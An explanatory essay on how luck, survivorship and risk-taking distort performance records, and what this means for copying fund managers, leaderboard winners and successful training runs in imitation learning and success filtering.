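# Choosing which agents to imitate when past performance is mostly luck

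## How luck and missing failures distort a performance record

People and machines both learn by copying. A saver gives money to the fund manager with the best results, a new trader sets an account to repeat another trader's orders, and an AI developer trains a model on recordings of someone else doing a task well. Each chooses whom to copy from what is essentially a list of candidates ranked by past results. The choice would be easy if ability alone produced those results, but when chance produces much of them, ranking first is far weaker evidence of ability than it looks. Simple statistics can show roughly how much weaker.

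### The vocabulary of imitation

Machine learning has a formal version of the problem. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as trying to learn a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule, now usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The demonstrator, called the "expert" in most of the literature, is the person or system whose behaviour the learner copies. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including the situations the demonstrator met, the actions it took and the outcome.

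The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The developer splits the trajectories into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it, then trains the new policy to predict the action from the situation, much as one trains a classifier to predict a label from a photograph. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes this training as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means making those actions as probable as possible under the new policy.

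This procedure does not check whether the actions were good. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. But in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues prefer the word "teacher" because the source of the behaviour may have no expert knowledge. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that a learner can also pick up a weak demonstrator's errors.

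The assumption does the most harm in a stochastic environment, where the same action in the same situation can lead to different outcomes. Markets are stochastic, and so is a software task that depends on an unreliable web service. The formal definition that Gavenski and colleagues use excludes such environments because it assumes that a situation and an action together determine the next situation. Under that definition, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again from the same starting point. When chance affects outcomes, a bad action can end well, and a learner that clones the trajectories with good endings will clone that action too.

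### A record as skill plus luck

The usual model of a record comes from the theory of mental tests, in which psychologists treat a test score as a true score plus an error. Applied to performance, it is that

record = skill + luck

where skill is the result an agent would average over very many repetitions under the same conditions, and luck is the part of a result that would differ if the same agent did the same thing again.

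Suppose that skill varies between agents with variance S (variance is the square of the standard deviation, the common measure of spread). Suppose also that luck adds variance L in each period, independently from one period to the next and equally for every agent. In a record that averages n periods, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance that luck contributes falls to L/n. The share of the variation between records that comes from skill is then

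reliability = S / (S + L/n)

which runs from 0 to 1. It is also the weight that a sensible observer gives to a record:

expected skill = group average + reliability × (record − group average)

The second formula is exact if skill and luck both follow a bell curve, and otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls each record towards the group average, and pulls harder the less reliable the record is. At a reliability of 1 the estimate equals the record, and at 0 it equals the group average. Farnam Street (2012) quotes the investment writer Michael Mauboussin, who traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people predict. A prediction has to combine the base rate with the individual case, and the more luck an activity involves, the more weight the base rate should get.

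The model implies regression to the mean. An agent keeps its skill in the next period but draws new luck, which averages zero. Its expected next record is therefore its expected skill, which is closer to the group average than its last record was. A star fund manager's results can decline without the manager becoming complacent, just as a poor manager's can improve without the manager learning anything. Researchers can test the model by measuring the same agents over two periods of equal length. The correlation between the two sets of records should equal the reliability. This correlation is one measure of persistence, the degree to which good later results follow good past ones.

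### A thousand agents over three years

If skill among 1,000 agents has a standard deviation of 1 point a year, and luck in each annual result has a standard deviation of 5 points, then the skill variance S is 1 and the luck variance L is 25. Averaging over three years reduces the luck variance to 25/3, or about 8.3, so the reliability of a three-year record is 1/9.3, or about 0.11.

The records have a standard deviation of about 3.06 points, the square root of 9.3. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best record in the group should be about 9.9 points above average. Multiplying by the reliability gives that agent an expected skill only about 1.1 points above average, so nearly nine of the 9.9 points were luck. The agent in first place has a roughly 13 per cent chance of having below-average skill. The most skilled agent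 of the thousand, some 3.2 points above average, is almost certainly further down the list.

Longer records help, but slowly:

| Length of record (years) | Reliability | Best record of 1,000 (points above average) | Expected skill of its holder (points above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

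Reliability reaches one half only after 25 years, when L/n has fallen to S. Few people run the same fund in the same way for that long, and markets change in the meantime, so it is doubtful that the conditions are still the same. The most spectacular records in the table are also the short ones, which are the least reliable, so choosing by how impressive a record looks can mislead.

These numbers are an illustration, and records in other activities are much more reliable. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, describes a method for American baseball. Teams' winning shares over a season have a standard deviation of 0.070. If every game were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation over 162 games would be about 0.039. Subtracting the square of the second figure from the square of the first gives the variance due to talent, and dividing that by the total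 variance gives a reliability of about 0.69. A team that wins 60 per cent of its games probably has the talent to win about 57 per cent. One season of baseball is therefore about six times as reliable as three years of results in the example above. The method works because the variation due to luck in coin tosses is known in advance. No such figure exists for a fund manager or a start-up founder, so an observer has to estimate it from repeated records.

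Shrinkage alone does not change the ranking. If all agents have equally long records and face the same amount of luck, the agent with the best record still has the highest expected skill. Luck reduces how much a learner should expect to gain by copying that agent, but it is not a reason to copy someone else. The ranking does change when some agents' records are more reliable than others. In the example, a manager who has averaged 4 points above average over 25 years has an expected skill of 2 points, nearly twice that of the star who was 9.9 points above average over three years.

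### Taking the best of many records at face value

If 1,024 people each call ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling all ten correctly, so on average one person will have a perfect record without any skill. The finance scholar Brad Barber made the same calculation for investment funds in Fortune (2014) and found that about two of 2,000 funds would beat the market ten years in a row by chance.

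In a speech published by Columbia Business School, Warren Buffett imagined 225 million Americans calling a coin flip each morning, with the losers dropping out. After twenty flips, about 215 people would have called every one correctly by chance, and some would be writing books about their method. Buffett told the story to argue against its usual moral, that winning records are just luck. If the flippers were orangutans and 40 of the 215 winners came from one zoo in Omaha, he said, one would want to know what the keeper fed them. He held that a group of investors who had learned from Benjamin Graham formed a similar cluster, and said he had identified them as superior beforehand rather than searching thousands of records for them. That is the right precaution, though readers have only his word that the list is complete. He also recognized that copying weakens this kind of evidence, since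 a hundred winners who had all repeated one persuasive person's calls would count as only one case.

Selection inflates the winner's record even when nobody cheats. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if you choose the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The gap grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it averages about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and about two with thirty. (With a thousand equally good options it would be 3.24, as in the example above.) Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with a Bayesian method before choosing. Shrinkage is the simplest such method.

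AI developers face this error whenever they pick a model from a leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a February 2026 snapshot of results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. Two systems shared the lead with 79.2 per cent. The researchers resampled the tasks many times, ranked the systems again each time, and estimated that selection had inflated the leading score by 0.9 points. They could not distinguish 13 of the 173 systems from the top. The best score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

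That is a mild case, because 500 tasks give a fairly reliable record. On a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, the estimated inflation was 3.86 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

The same thing happens when a machine learns from selected examples. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring one per cent of a large batch of runs keeps mostly lucky ones, and a policy trained on them will usually score well below the runs it learned from. The damage need not be great, since the selected runs may still be somewhat better than the rest. Unlike the saver, the developer can also run a machine demonstrator again to test it. Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's two scores differed by 2.38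 points on average, and a correction they developed reduced the difference to 0.73.

### Never seeing the failures

In the coin-flipping contest, everyone's record is visible, so an observer who knows that 1,024 people took part can work out whether a perfect score is evidence of skill. Survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that remain visible after failures have dropped out, prevents this check. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a study of successful software companies whose data cover only firms still in business. The survivors have technically expert founders, venture capital and good connections, but the data don't show how many failed firms had them too. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, illustrates the problem for his students by pointing out that all successful executives brush their teeth, a habit they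 presumably share with unsuccessful ones.

If every one of the thousand agents with a below-average three-year record is missing from the data, as closed investment funds can be missing from a database, the remaining records average about 2.4 points above the true average of the whole group. A learner who applies shrinkage with the correct reliability of 0.11 will then pull the top record of 9.9 towards 2.4 instead of towards zero. The learner will estimate the top agent's skill at 3.2 points, three times what the estimate should be. Shrinkage corrects for luck only if the learner knows the true average of the whole group, and the missing failures have distorted the average the learner sees.

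Both errors occur on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and did not have to publish the scores of those it dropped. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations too high. The researchers also tested the effect of noise alone by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

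The operator, Arena, answered that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. It is. But noise is just what a developer profits from by publishing the higher of two scores, and a reader who does not know how many scores went unpublished cannot correct for it. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The objection does not depend on who raises it.)

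Developers of AI agents remove failures on purpose. In success filtering, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, they train only on the trajectories that ended well. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard method for training agents built on language models; in software tasks, developers discard every run whose code fails the tests. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the method for mathematics as sampling several solutions to a problem and keeping those with the correct final answer.

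Without the failed runs, there is nothing to compare the successful ones with. A step that occurs in six out of ten successful runs looks like good practice, even if it also occurs in nine out of ten failed ones, and a policy cloned from the successes will keep taking it six times in ten. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that this kind of training rewards good answers but never penalises bad ones, so a recurrent mistake gets no direct correction. *Physical AI* observes that a cloned policy also makes small errors, such as a misaligned grasp, that lead it into situations its demonstrations do not cover. Discarding failures reduces the data on those situations, though successful runs that include a slip and a recovery still provide some.

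### Mistaking risk-taking for skill

Krakovsky writes that Denrell got his idea at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell realized that people need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Firms with risky strategies tend to perform very well or very badly, while cautious firms tend to fall in the middle. Anyone who studies only the successful firms will therefore find that success is associated with risk, even if risk doesn't improve average performance.

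Missing failures make this error worse, but it also occurs without them. Suppose a safe method earns 5 points every time, while a risky one earns 30 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, an average of 3. If a hundred people use each method, the top ten or so will all be users of the risky one, so the ranking favours the worse method even when every record is included. The model set out earlier does not cover this case because it gave all agents the same luck variance L. When that variance differs, the agents with the most variable results are concentrated at the top and bottom of the ranking.

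Luck and risk also have different consequences for the learner. Someone who copies a merely lucky agent doesn't inherit the luck and ends up with roughly average skill, which is disappointing but seldom disastrous. Someone who copies a risky method does take on its risk. In the example, that learner gives up 5 certain points for a gamble that yields nothing nine times in ten. A machine can adopt the gamble more thoroughly than a person would. If the developer keeps only runs that earned more than 5 points, every example in the training data shows the gamble, so the policy learns to gamble each time.

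### Three views on whom to copy

One view is that a learner should copy what succeeded, because the most successful agents may be both luckier and better than the others (*A normative theory of luck*, 2023). A second is that a learner should distrust the top performer and look to lower-ranked agents, whose results depend less on extreme luck or extreme risk. A third is that a learner should judge agents by whether their decisions were sound, regardless of how they turned out.

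The disagreement is partly about facts. Copying success helps only if records persist, and whether they do may well differ between baseball teams and fund managers. It also matters whether the learner copies the demonstrator's gambles along with its skill, and perhaps takes larger ones. In the simple model, luck is drawn anew each period from the same distribution for everyone, so the agent with the best record is still the best one to copy. But if early luck compounds, as when a song's popularity attracts more listeners, the top performers may be less skilled than those ranked just below them. The third view depends on whether anyone can judge conduct better than results. People who judge conduct also make errors, and they usually already know the results.

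## The case for copying what succeeded

In the model of skill plus luck, the agent with the best record also has the highest expected skill, even when most of the record is luck. If noise weakens the evidence in a good result without reversing it, a learner who favours methods with good results should gain a lot when luck is minor, gain a little when luck dominates, and seldom lose. Economists and machine learning researchers have proved versions of this claim, but only for some ways of copying, which don't include always copying whoever did best.

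### Copying in proportion to the difference

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), the economist Karl Schlag asked how people should copy others when they know very little. In his model, every member of a population repeatedly chooses from the same few actions, and each action yields a random payoff between a known minimum and maximum. After each round, each member sees one other member's action and payoff before choosing again. Members forget earlier rounds and do not know how likely any payoff is.

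Schlag looked for rules under which the population's average expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the odds behind each action and however many members currently use it. Never switching passes this test trivially. Of all the rules that pass, Schlag recommends one that raises the average as fast as any of them. A member changes action only by copying, never copies someone who earned less, and copies someone who earned more with

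probability of copying = (their payoff − own payoff) / (maximum payoff − minimum payoff)

Copying anyone who earned more fails the test, though it seems a simpler rule. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 10. A safe action always pays 2. A risky action pays 10 four times in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 4 and is the better choice. The table shows how many people switch when users of the two actions observe each other.

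| Rule for copying the other person | Safe users who switch | Risky users who switch | Net movement towards the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy if they earned more | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Schlag's rule | 32% | 12% | +20 points |
| Copy with probability (their payoff / 10) | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
| Copy with probability (10 − own payoff) / 10 | 80% | 60% | +20 points |

Under the simple rule, people drift towards the safe action, even though it is worse, and in a very large population everyone ends up using it. This happens because the rule depends only on how often one action beats the other, and not by how much. The safe action wins six comparisons in ten, but only by 2 points each time, while the risky action wins by 8.

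Under a proportional rule, the chance of switching also depends on the size of the win. Members see only actual payoffs, which include luck, but the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Across many meetings, net movement therefore depends only on the actions' true average payoffs. Here it is (4 − 2)/10, or 20 percentage points. Many members still switch to the worse action after bad luck, but more switch to the better one. Schlag also proved the converse, that a rule can pass the test in every environment only if net switching between two actions is proportional to the difference in payoffs. The last three rules in the table all satisfy this condition, and Schlag's gets the same result with the least switching.

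The simple rule still fails when people see more results. In a companion paper, *Which one should I imitate?* (Schlag, 1996), each member sees two others and copies the best of the three results. If the risky action now pays 10 three times in ten, it averages 3, which is still better than the safe one, yet people drift towards the safe one. With many more observations, people can instead favour a gamble that is worse on average. In the earlier choice between a certain 5 points and a gamble that sometimes pays 30 but averages only 3, suppose everyone copies the best result among twenty others and themselves. A large population that starts evenly split then ends up with about 85 per cent gambling, whereas Schlag's original rule would move it towards the safe method.

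With two actions in use, Schlag's rule raises the average payoff each round by

gain = (share using one) × (share using the other) × (difference in average payoffs)² / (maximum − minimum)

In the table's example, an evenly split population gains 0.1 points a round. If the averages stayed the same but rare windfalls widened the range of payoffs to 100, the gain would fall to 0.01. It would not become negative, because it depends on the square of the difference between the averages.

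The average member gains from the rule, but someone who already uses the better action can only lose by switching, and 12 per cent of risky users do switch when they meet a safe user. The rule suits people with no memory. Someone who can tally results over many rounds could eventually use a more elaborate rule, and Schlag suggests using this one while they gather the information.

### A population that learns like one agent

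The same reasoning gives a formula for how a whole population changes. In a rule that evolutionary game theorists call imitation of success, payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each member copies a randomly chosen other member with a probability equal to that other member's payoff.

Let p be the share of members who use some action, q the action's average payoff and v the average payoff of the whole population. The share who use something else is 1 − p. Each of them meets a user of the action with probability p and then switches with an average probability of q, so the inflow is p(1 − p)q. Users of the action leave when they copy someone who uses another. Those other users contribute v − pq to the population's average payoff, so the outflow is p(v − pq). Subtracting the outflow from the inflow leaves

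change in p = p(q − v)

This is the Taylor replicator dynamic, which biologists introduced as a model of natural selection. An action's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if its payoff is below average. Schlag's rule produces the same equation, with payoffs scaled by their range. In the table's example, the population is evenly split and the average scaled payoff is 0.3. The risky action's scaled payoff is 0.4, so its share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one round.

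Earlier derivations usually assumed that members know the true average payoff of each action. In *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) showed that a single noisy payoff is enough if the population is infinitely large, because individual good and bad luck cancel out.

They also connected the equation to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In an old method called Cross Learning, a single agent keeps a probability for each action. After it takes an action and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, it moves that action's probability a fraction r of the way towards 1 and shrinks all the others by the same fraction. The expected change in an action's probability is again p(q − v), where p is now the chance that the agent picks that action. A very large population of imitators, none of whom has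 to work out which action is best, is therefore mathematically equivalent to one reinforcement learner that tries its actions many times in parallel.

Copying what succeeded needs a large population, because once the last user of an option gives it up, nobody is left to copy. Soma and colleagues simulated swarms that chose among ten options with noisy estimates of their quality, using a related rule based on how honey bees choose a nest site. Five hundred scouts were enough to find the best option, while much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one.

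Members' luck must also be independent. In *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014) analysed luck that affects everyone who uses the same strategy, as when a long winter favours every squirrel that stored plenty of nuts. Such luck doesn't cancel out, however many squirrels there are. If all strategies are equally good on average, one eventually takes over by chance, and each strategy's probability of doing so equals its initial share. A worse strategy is certain to die out if the gap in average payoffs is larger than half the sum of the two strategies' shock variances, but with bigger shocks it can survive indefinitely. Investment funds that follow the same style share their luck, so a thousand of them may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent records. They also found that the problem disappears when members compare strategies by their cumulative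 payoffs, because shared luck averages out over time.

### How success filtering works

AI developers copy success on an industrial scale. Success filtering has four steps:

1. The developer takes a behaviour policy, often the current version of the model in training, and runs it many times on a set of tasks.
2. An automatic check or a human rater labels each trajectory a success or a failure.
3. The developer discards the failures.
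4. The developer trains the model by behavioural cloning on the rest.

The developer can then repeat the process with the new model as the behaviour policy. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the choice of each token, although the label applies only to the whole text.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls copying what succeeded a core component of the training that language models receive after learning to predict text. Russo's examples include Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning when it reached the right answer. Other developers have used the idea to teach language models to call software tools, and to improve robots by training them on practice runs that an automatic detector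 had marked as successful. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, also cite a robot-control model that learned from other robots' successful trajectories.

### What filtering achieves with unlimited data

Until recently nobody had worked out exactly what problem this procedure solves. Russo starts from the policy that it would produce with unlimited data and perfect training. Write π₀(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of eventual success after that action, if the behaviour policy makes all later choices, and let V(s) be the chance of success from s before the action is chosen, which is the average of Q over the behaviour policy's actions. Cloning the successes reproduces the probability of each action given that the run succeeded. By Bayes' rule, that is

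π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Russo calls π₊ the success-conditioned policy. Under it, an action that leads to success 20 per cent more often than average becomes 20 per cent more likely to be chosen. For a single decision, Soma and colleagues derived the same formula for honey bees, whose scouts advertise each site for a time proportional to its quality.

The formula addresses part of the worry about discarding failures, because it shows that lucky runs still contain bad actions, but fewer than the full set of runs. The bad step from the earlier example occurs in 60% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, the behaviour policy took that step in 75% of runs, while a policy cloned from the successes takes it in only 60%.

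How much the policy improves depends on what Russo calls action-influence:

action-influence(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s))²

The standard deviation weights each action by how often the behaviour policy picks it. Action-influence is thus the squared coefficient of variation of success rates across actions. It is zero if every action has the same chance of success, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

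Russo's central result is that three quantities are exactly equal in every situation:

- the relative advantage, which is the expected gain in the chance of success from making one choice with π₊ and all later ones with π₀, divided by V(s);
- the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum over actions of (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀;
- the action-influence.

In this proof, A stands for Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which an action beats the average. By Bayes' rule, π₊/π₀ = 1 + A/V. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π₊/π₀ − 1)² under the old policy, so it equals the average of (A/V)², which is the action-influence. The expected value of A under the new policy is the old-policy average of (1 + A/V) × A. Since A averages zero under the old policy, this reduces to the average of A²/V, and dividing by V gives the action-influence again.

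We can check this with the bad step if it is the only decision that matters. Runs that include it succeed 40 per cent of the time and runs without it 80 per cent. The action-influence and the policy change are both 0.12, so the success rate should rise by 12 per cent of its original value, from 50 to 56 per cent. Direct calculation gives the same result: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Action-influence is a square, so it is never negative, and making one choice with the new policy cannot reduce the chance of success in any situation. A standard dynamic programming argument extends this to every choice and shows that the chance of success from any situation rises, as a proportion of V(s), by at least the action-influence there. Exact success conditioning therefore cannot lower the overall success rate. This holds even in a stochastic environment, because Q already averages over the lucky turns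 that helped the successful runs and that the new policy can't reproduce.

Russo also proved that π₊ achieves the largest gain, to a first approximation, of any policy within a certain chi-squared distance of the behaviour policy, and that the action-influence sets this distance. Researchers call such a limit a trust region. Popular reinforcement learning methods such as PPO also use one, but the developer chooses its size. The chi-squared limit is especially strict for rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a policy within a fixed chi-squared distance can raise that probability only to roughly the square root of δ.

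### When luck dominates

Russo's example is a choice between two slot machines, or "arms". One pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each arm half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. The success-conditioned policy picks the better arm with probability 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. Always picking the better arm would achieve 0.505, so one round of filtering achieves 1 per cent of the possible gain.

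The connection with reliability is close. Treat each action as an agent and one run as its record. Reliability is then the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between actions, and a little algebra gives

relative gain = reliability × (chance of failure / chance of success)

In the two-armed example, failure and success are equally likely, and both the reliability and the relative gain are 0.0001. As luck accounts for more of the variation, the benefit of copying success shrinks towards zero but stays positive. The formula also gives a larger relative gain when success is rare. At the same reliability, a policy that succeeds one time in ten gains nine times as much, relative to its initial success rate, as one that succeeds half the time.

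So where luck dominates, copying success is harmless and nearly useless. Unlike a saver who copies a fund manager, a developer can measure the gain without new runs or labels. The gain equals the change in the policy, which the developer can calculate by comparing the old and new models on the successful runs already collected.

### What the guarantee requires

The success label must match what the developer wants. If a program is labelled a success for passing its tests, and faulty programs can pass them, filtering raises the pass rate but may make the programs worse. When results are scores instead of successes and failures, Russo keeps the guarantee by scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each run a success with a probability equal to its score. The average score then cannot fall because, as with Schlag's rule, a run's chance of being copied is proportional to its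 result. Keeping every run above a cut-off score breaks this proportionality, and a high cut-off can favour gambles.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. In the two-armed example, suppose the developer trains on 1,000 successful runs. On average 505 of them used the better arm, but the standard deviation is about 16. There is more than a one in three chance that the worse arm appears more often, in which case the trained policy will slightly prefer it. The typical error in the success rate is about 0.00016, three times the expected gain. With limited data, copying successful runs can therefore lower the success rate, though it is unlikely to lower it by much. Russo gives a bound on the harm from imperfect training. In this example, the bound guarantees improvement only if the policy's average prediction loss is within about five billionths of the best possible value.

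Finally, the developer needs to know the behaviour policy, because the theorem guarantees improvement only over that policy. A model that already does better than the runs it learns from can get worse by copying their successes, just as a risky user in Schlag's population can lose by switching. Runs from a mixture of policies fit the theorem only if the "situation" includes the whole history of the run. Knowing the behaviour policy also partly makes up for the missing failures, because dividing an action's frequency among the successes by its frequency under the policy gives Q/V, its success rate relative to the average. A reader of success stories knows only how common a habit is among successful people, so it is hard to learn anything from the fact that successful executives brush their teeth, though copying a habit that everybody already has does no harm.

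### Repeating the step

One round of filtering does little, but the gains accumulate over many rounds. Brun and Sun proved that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the performance of the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. They credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier convergence proof for an equivalent method, under somewhat different assumptions. Brun and Sun's paper adds explicit limits on how many rounds convergence takes.

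For a single decision, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate to the power k. Five rounds would reduce the bad step from 75 per cent of runs to under 9 per cent. In the two-armed example, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better arm by only 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the policy takes 110 rounds to reach the point where it picks that arm nine times in ten. A developer who counted each arm's successes and failures would need about 20,000 runs of each before the gap between their success rates was twice its standard error. The developer could then switch to the better arm at once.

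For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best result grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, although the multiplier becomes very large when the two best actions are close in value. For tasks with many steps, where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun could prove only a bound that grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case bounds, and typical problems may take fewer rounds. Standard planning methods that calculate the value of each action still have much better guarantees. Brun and Sun argue that slowness has a benefit because a policy that changes gradually is less likely to go badly wrong.

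Their proof assumes that every update is exact. With finite data, repeated filtering can go wrong by chance, as a small swarm of bees can. If the developer in the two-armed example kept only 50 successful runs per round and fitted the policy to them perfectly, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about a 27 per cent chance that the worse arm would eventually take over completely. With 1,000 successes per round, that chance is negligible. No amount of data helps with an action that the first policy never tried, because that action can't appear among the successes.

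## The case against copying the top performer

Schlag's rule and exact success filtering spread a learner's copying over many results, in proportion to how good each one was. People more often copy whoever has the best record. In the simple model of skill plus luck, they still choose the right agent but expect too much. But Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study organisations, argued in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012) that beyond some point a better record is evidence of lower skill. The top performer may then be a worse agent to copy than someone who only did well.

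This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that the best performer is seldom the most able. In the toy model of *Why the tails come apart*, where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, the smartest person is rarely the richest, but average intelligence still rises with wealth, even at the top. Denrell and Liu think average ability can fall as performance rises near the top, because top performers are often people whose wildest predictions happened to come true, or people whose early good fortune grew through rich-get-richer dynamics.

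### Steady agents and wild agents

Suppose half of a large group of agents are steady, with a skill of 1 and luck with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are wild, with a skill of 0 and luck with a standard deviation of 4. A learner sees one record, r, for each agent and cannot tell which kind it is. If luck follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the agent is steady = 4 × exp(r²/32 − (r − 1)²/2)

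Steady agents have a skill of 1 and wild agents have a skill of 0, so an agent's expected skill equals the chance that it is steady. The table compares this case with two others in which every agent has the same amount of luck.

| Record | Chance of skill 1 if luck is 1 for skilled agents and 4 for unskilled | Chance of skill 1 if luck is 1 for all | Chance of skill 1 if luck is 4 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
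| −2 | 5% | 8% | 46% |
| 0 | 71% | 38% | 49% |
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 51% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% | 54% |
| 4 | 7% | 97% | 55% |
| 6 | below 0.01% | 99.6% | 59% |

When luck affects some agents' records more than others', expected skill peaks at a record of about 1.07 and then falls sharply. A record of 6 is five standard deviations above the average for a steady agent but only one and a half above the average for a wild one, so almost all agents who achieve it are wild.

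With equal luck the decline cannot occur. Take any two skill levels, a and a lower one b, and let σ be the standard deviation of everyone's luck. A record of r multiplies the odds of a against b by

exp((a − b) × (r − (a + b)/2) / σ²)

which always rises with r. A higher record therefore shifts probability from every lower skill level to every higher one, and expected skill must go up. Once luck differs between agents, the formula also contains r². Far enough from the average, that term outweighs any difference in skill.

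Expected skill can fall as records improve even when the wild agents are no less skilled on average, because the fall comes from a difference in reliability that the learner cannot see. Suppose skill in both groups follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only their luck differs, as before. Expected skill is then 0.60 at a record of 2 but 0.32 at a record of 5. After that it climbs again, because nearly everyone with such a high record is wild, and the wild agents with the best records are somewhat more skilled than the rest. It does not get back to 0.60 until the record passes 10.

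A learner who ranks everybody and copies the winner picks an extreme record every time. In the first example, with fifty agents of each kind, the one in first place is almost certain to be wild. Extreme records are less of a problem for an employer who assesses one applicant at a time, because they are rare. Only about 3 per cent of agents score above 6, and among good records, wild agents outnumber steady ones only above 2.8, where about one agent in seven is found. *A normative theory of luck* recounts a 1991 model of the ranking problem by the organisation theorist James March. Many firms compete, and each draws its performance from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the widest spread, whatever its mean.

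A better reply is that learners can often find out how volatile an agent is. If the steady and wild agents each produced five separate annual results, a learner could sort them correctly about 96 per cent of the time from how much each agent's results varied. The learner could then shrink each record according to its reliability, which would remove the paradox. This works less well when agents choose their own volatility and hide it. For example, a strategy that earns small regular gains but very occasionally loses everything looks steady until the loss occurs.

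*Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) models an agent who knows its own quality, wants to keep its job and can make its results more or less noisy. In equilibrium, the employer distrusts extreme results in either direction and keeps the agent only if its result falls within a middle range. So it can be sensible to distrust top results even when everyone knows about this distrust and adapts to it.

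### When early luck feeds on itself

Denrell and Liu's other mechanism works wherever success makes further success more likely, even if no one gambles. They simulated a game of 50 rounds, each a success or a failure. Five million players took part, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Each drew a level of skill and a level of dependence, meaning how much one round's result affected the next. Average skill rose with the number of successes up to about 40 and then fell, so players with a perfect 50 were not the most skilled.

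A smaller version of the game shows why. Each player plays ten rounds with a chance of success of either 0.6 or 0.4, and there are equal numbers of each. The rounds are independent for half the players, while for the rest the first result is repeated in the other nine rounds. Anyone with nine successes must have played independent rounds, because repetition can produce only ten or none, and the chance that this player has the higher skill is 96 per cent. A player with ten successes almost certainly won one round and had the result repeated, so the chance of higher skill is only 60 per cent, the same as after a single success.

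The bottom of the ranking is distorted in the same way. A player with no successes has a 40 per cent chance of being one of the better players, compared with 4 per cent for a player with one success. Liu (2017), in *Strategizing with others' misperceptions of luck in extreme performances*, concludes more generally that higher performance indicates higher skill only in the moderate range, and that observers should shrink their skill estimates more strongly towards the mean at both extremes.

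People seem to find it hard to accept that the top performers may not be the most skilled. In an experiment the University of Warwick described when the 2012 paper came out, 58 per cent of observers took the most successful players for the most skilled, even though they had clear feedback and an incentive to judge accurately.

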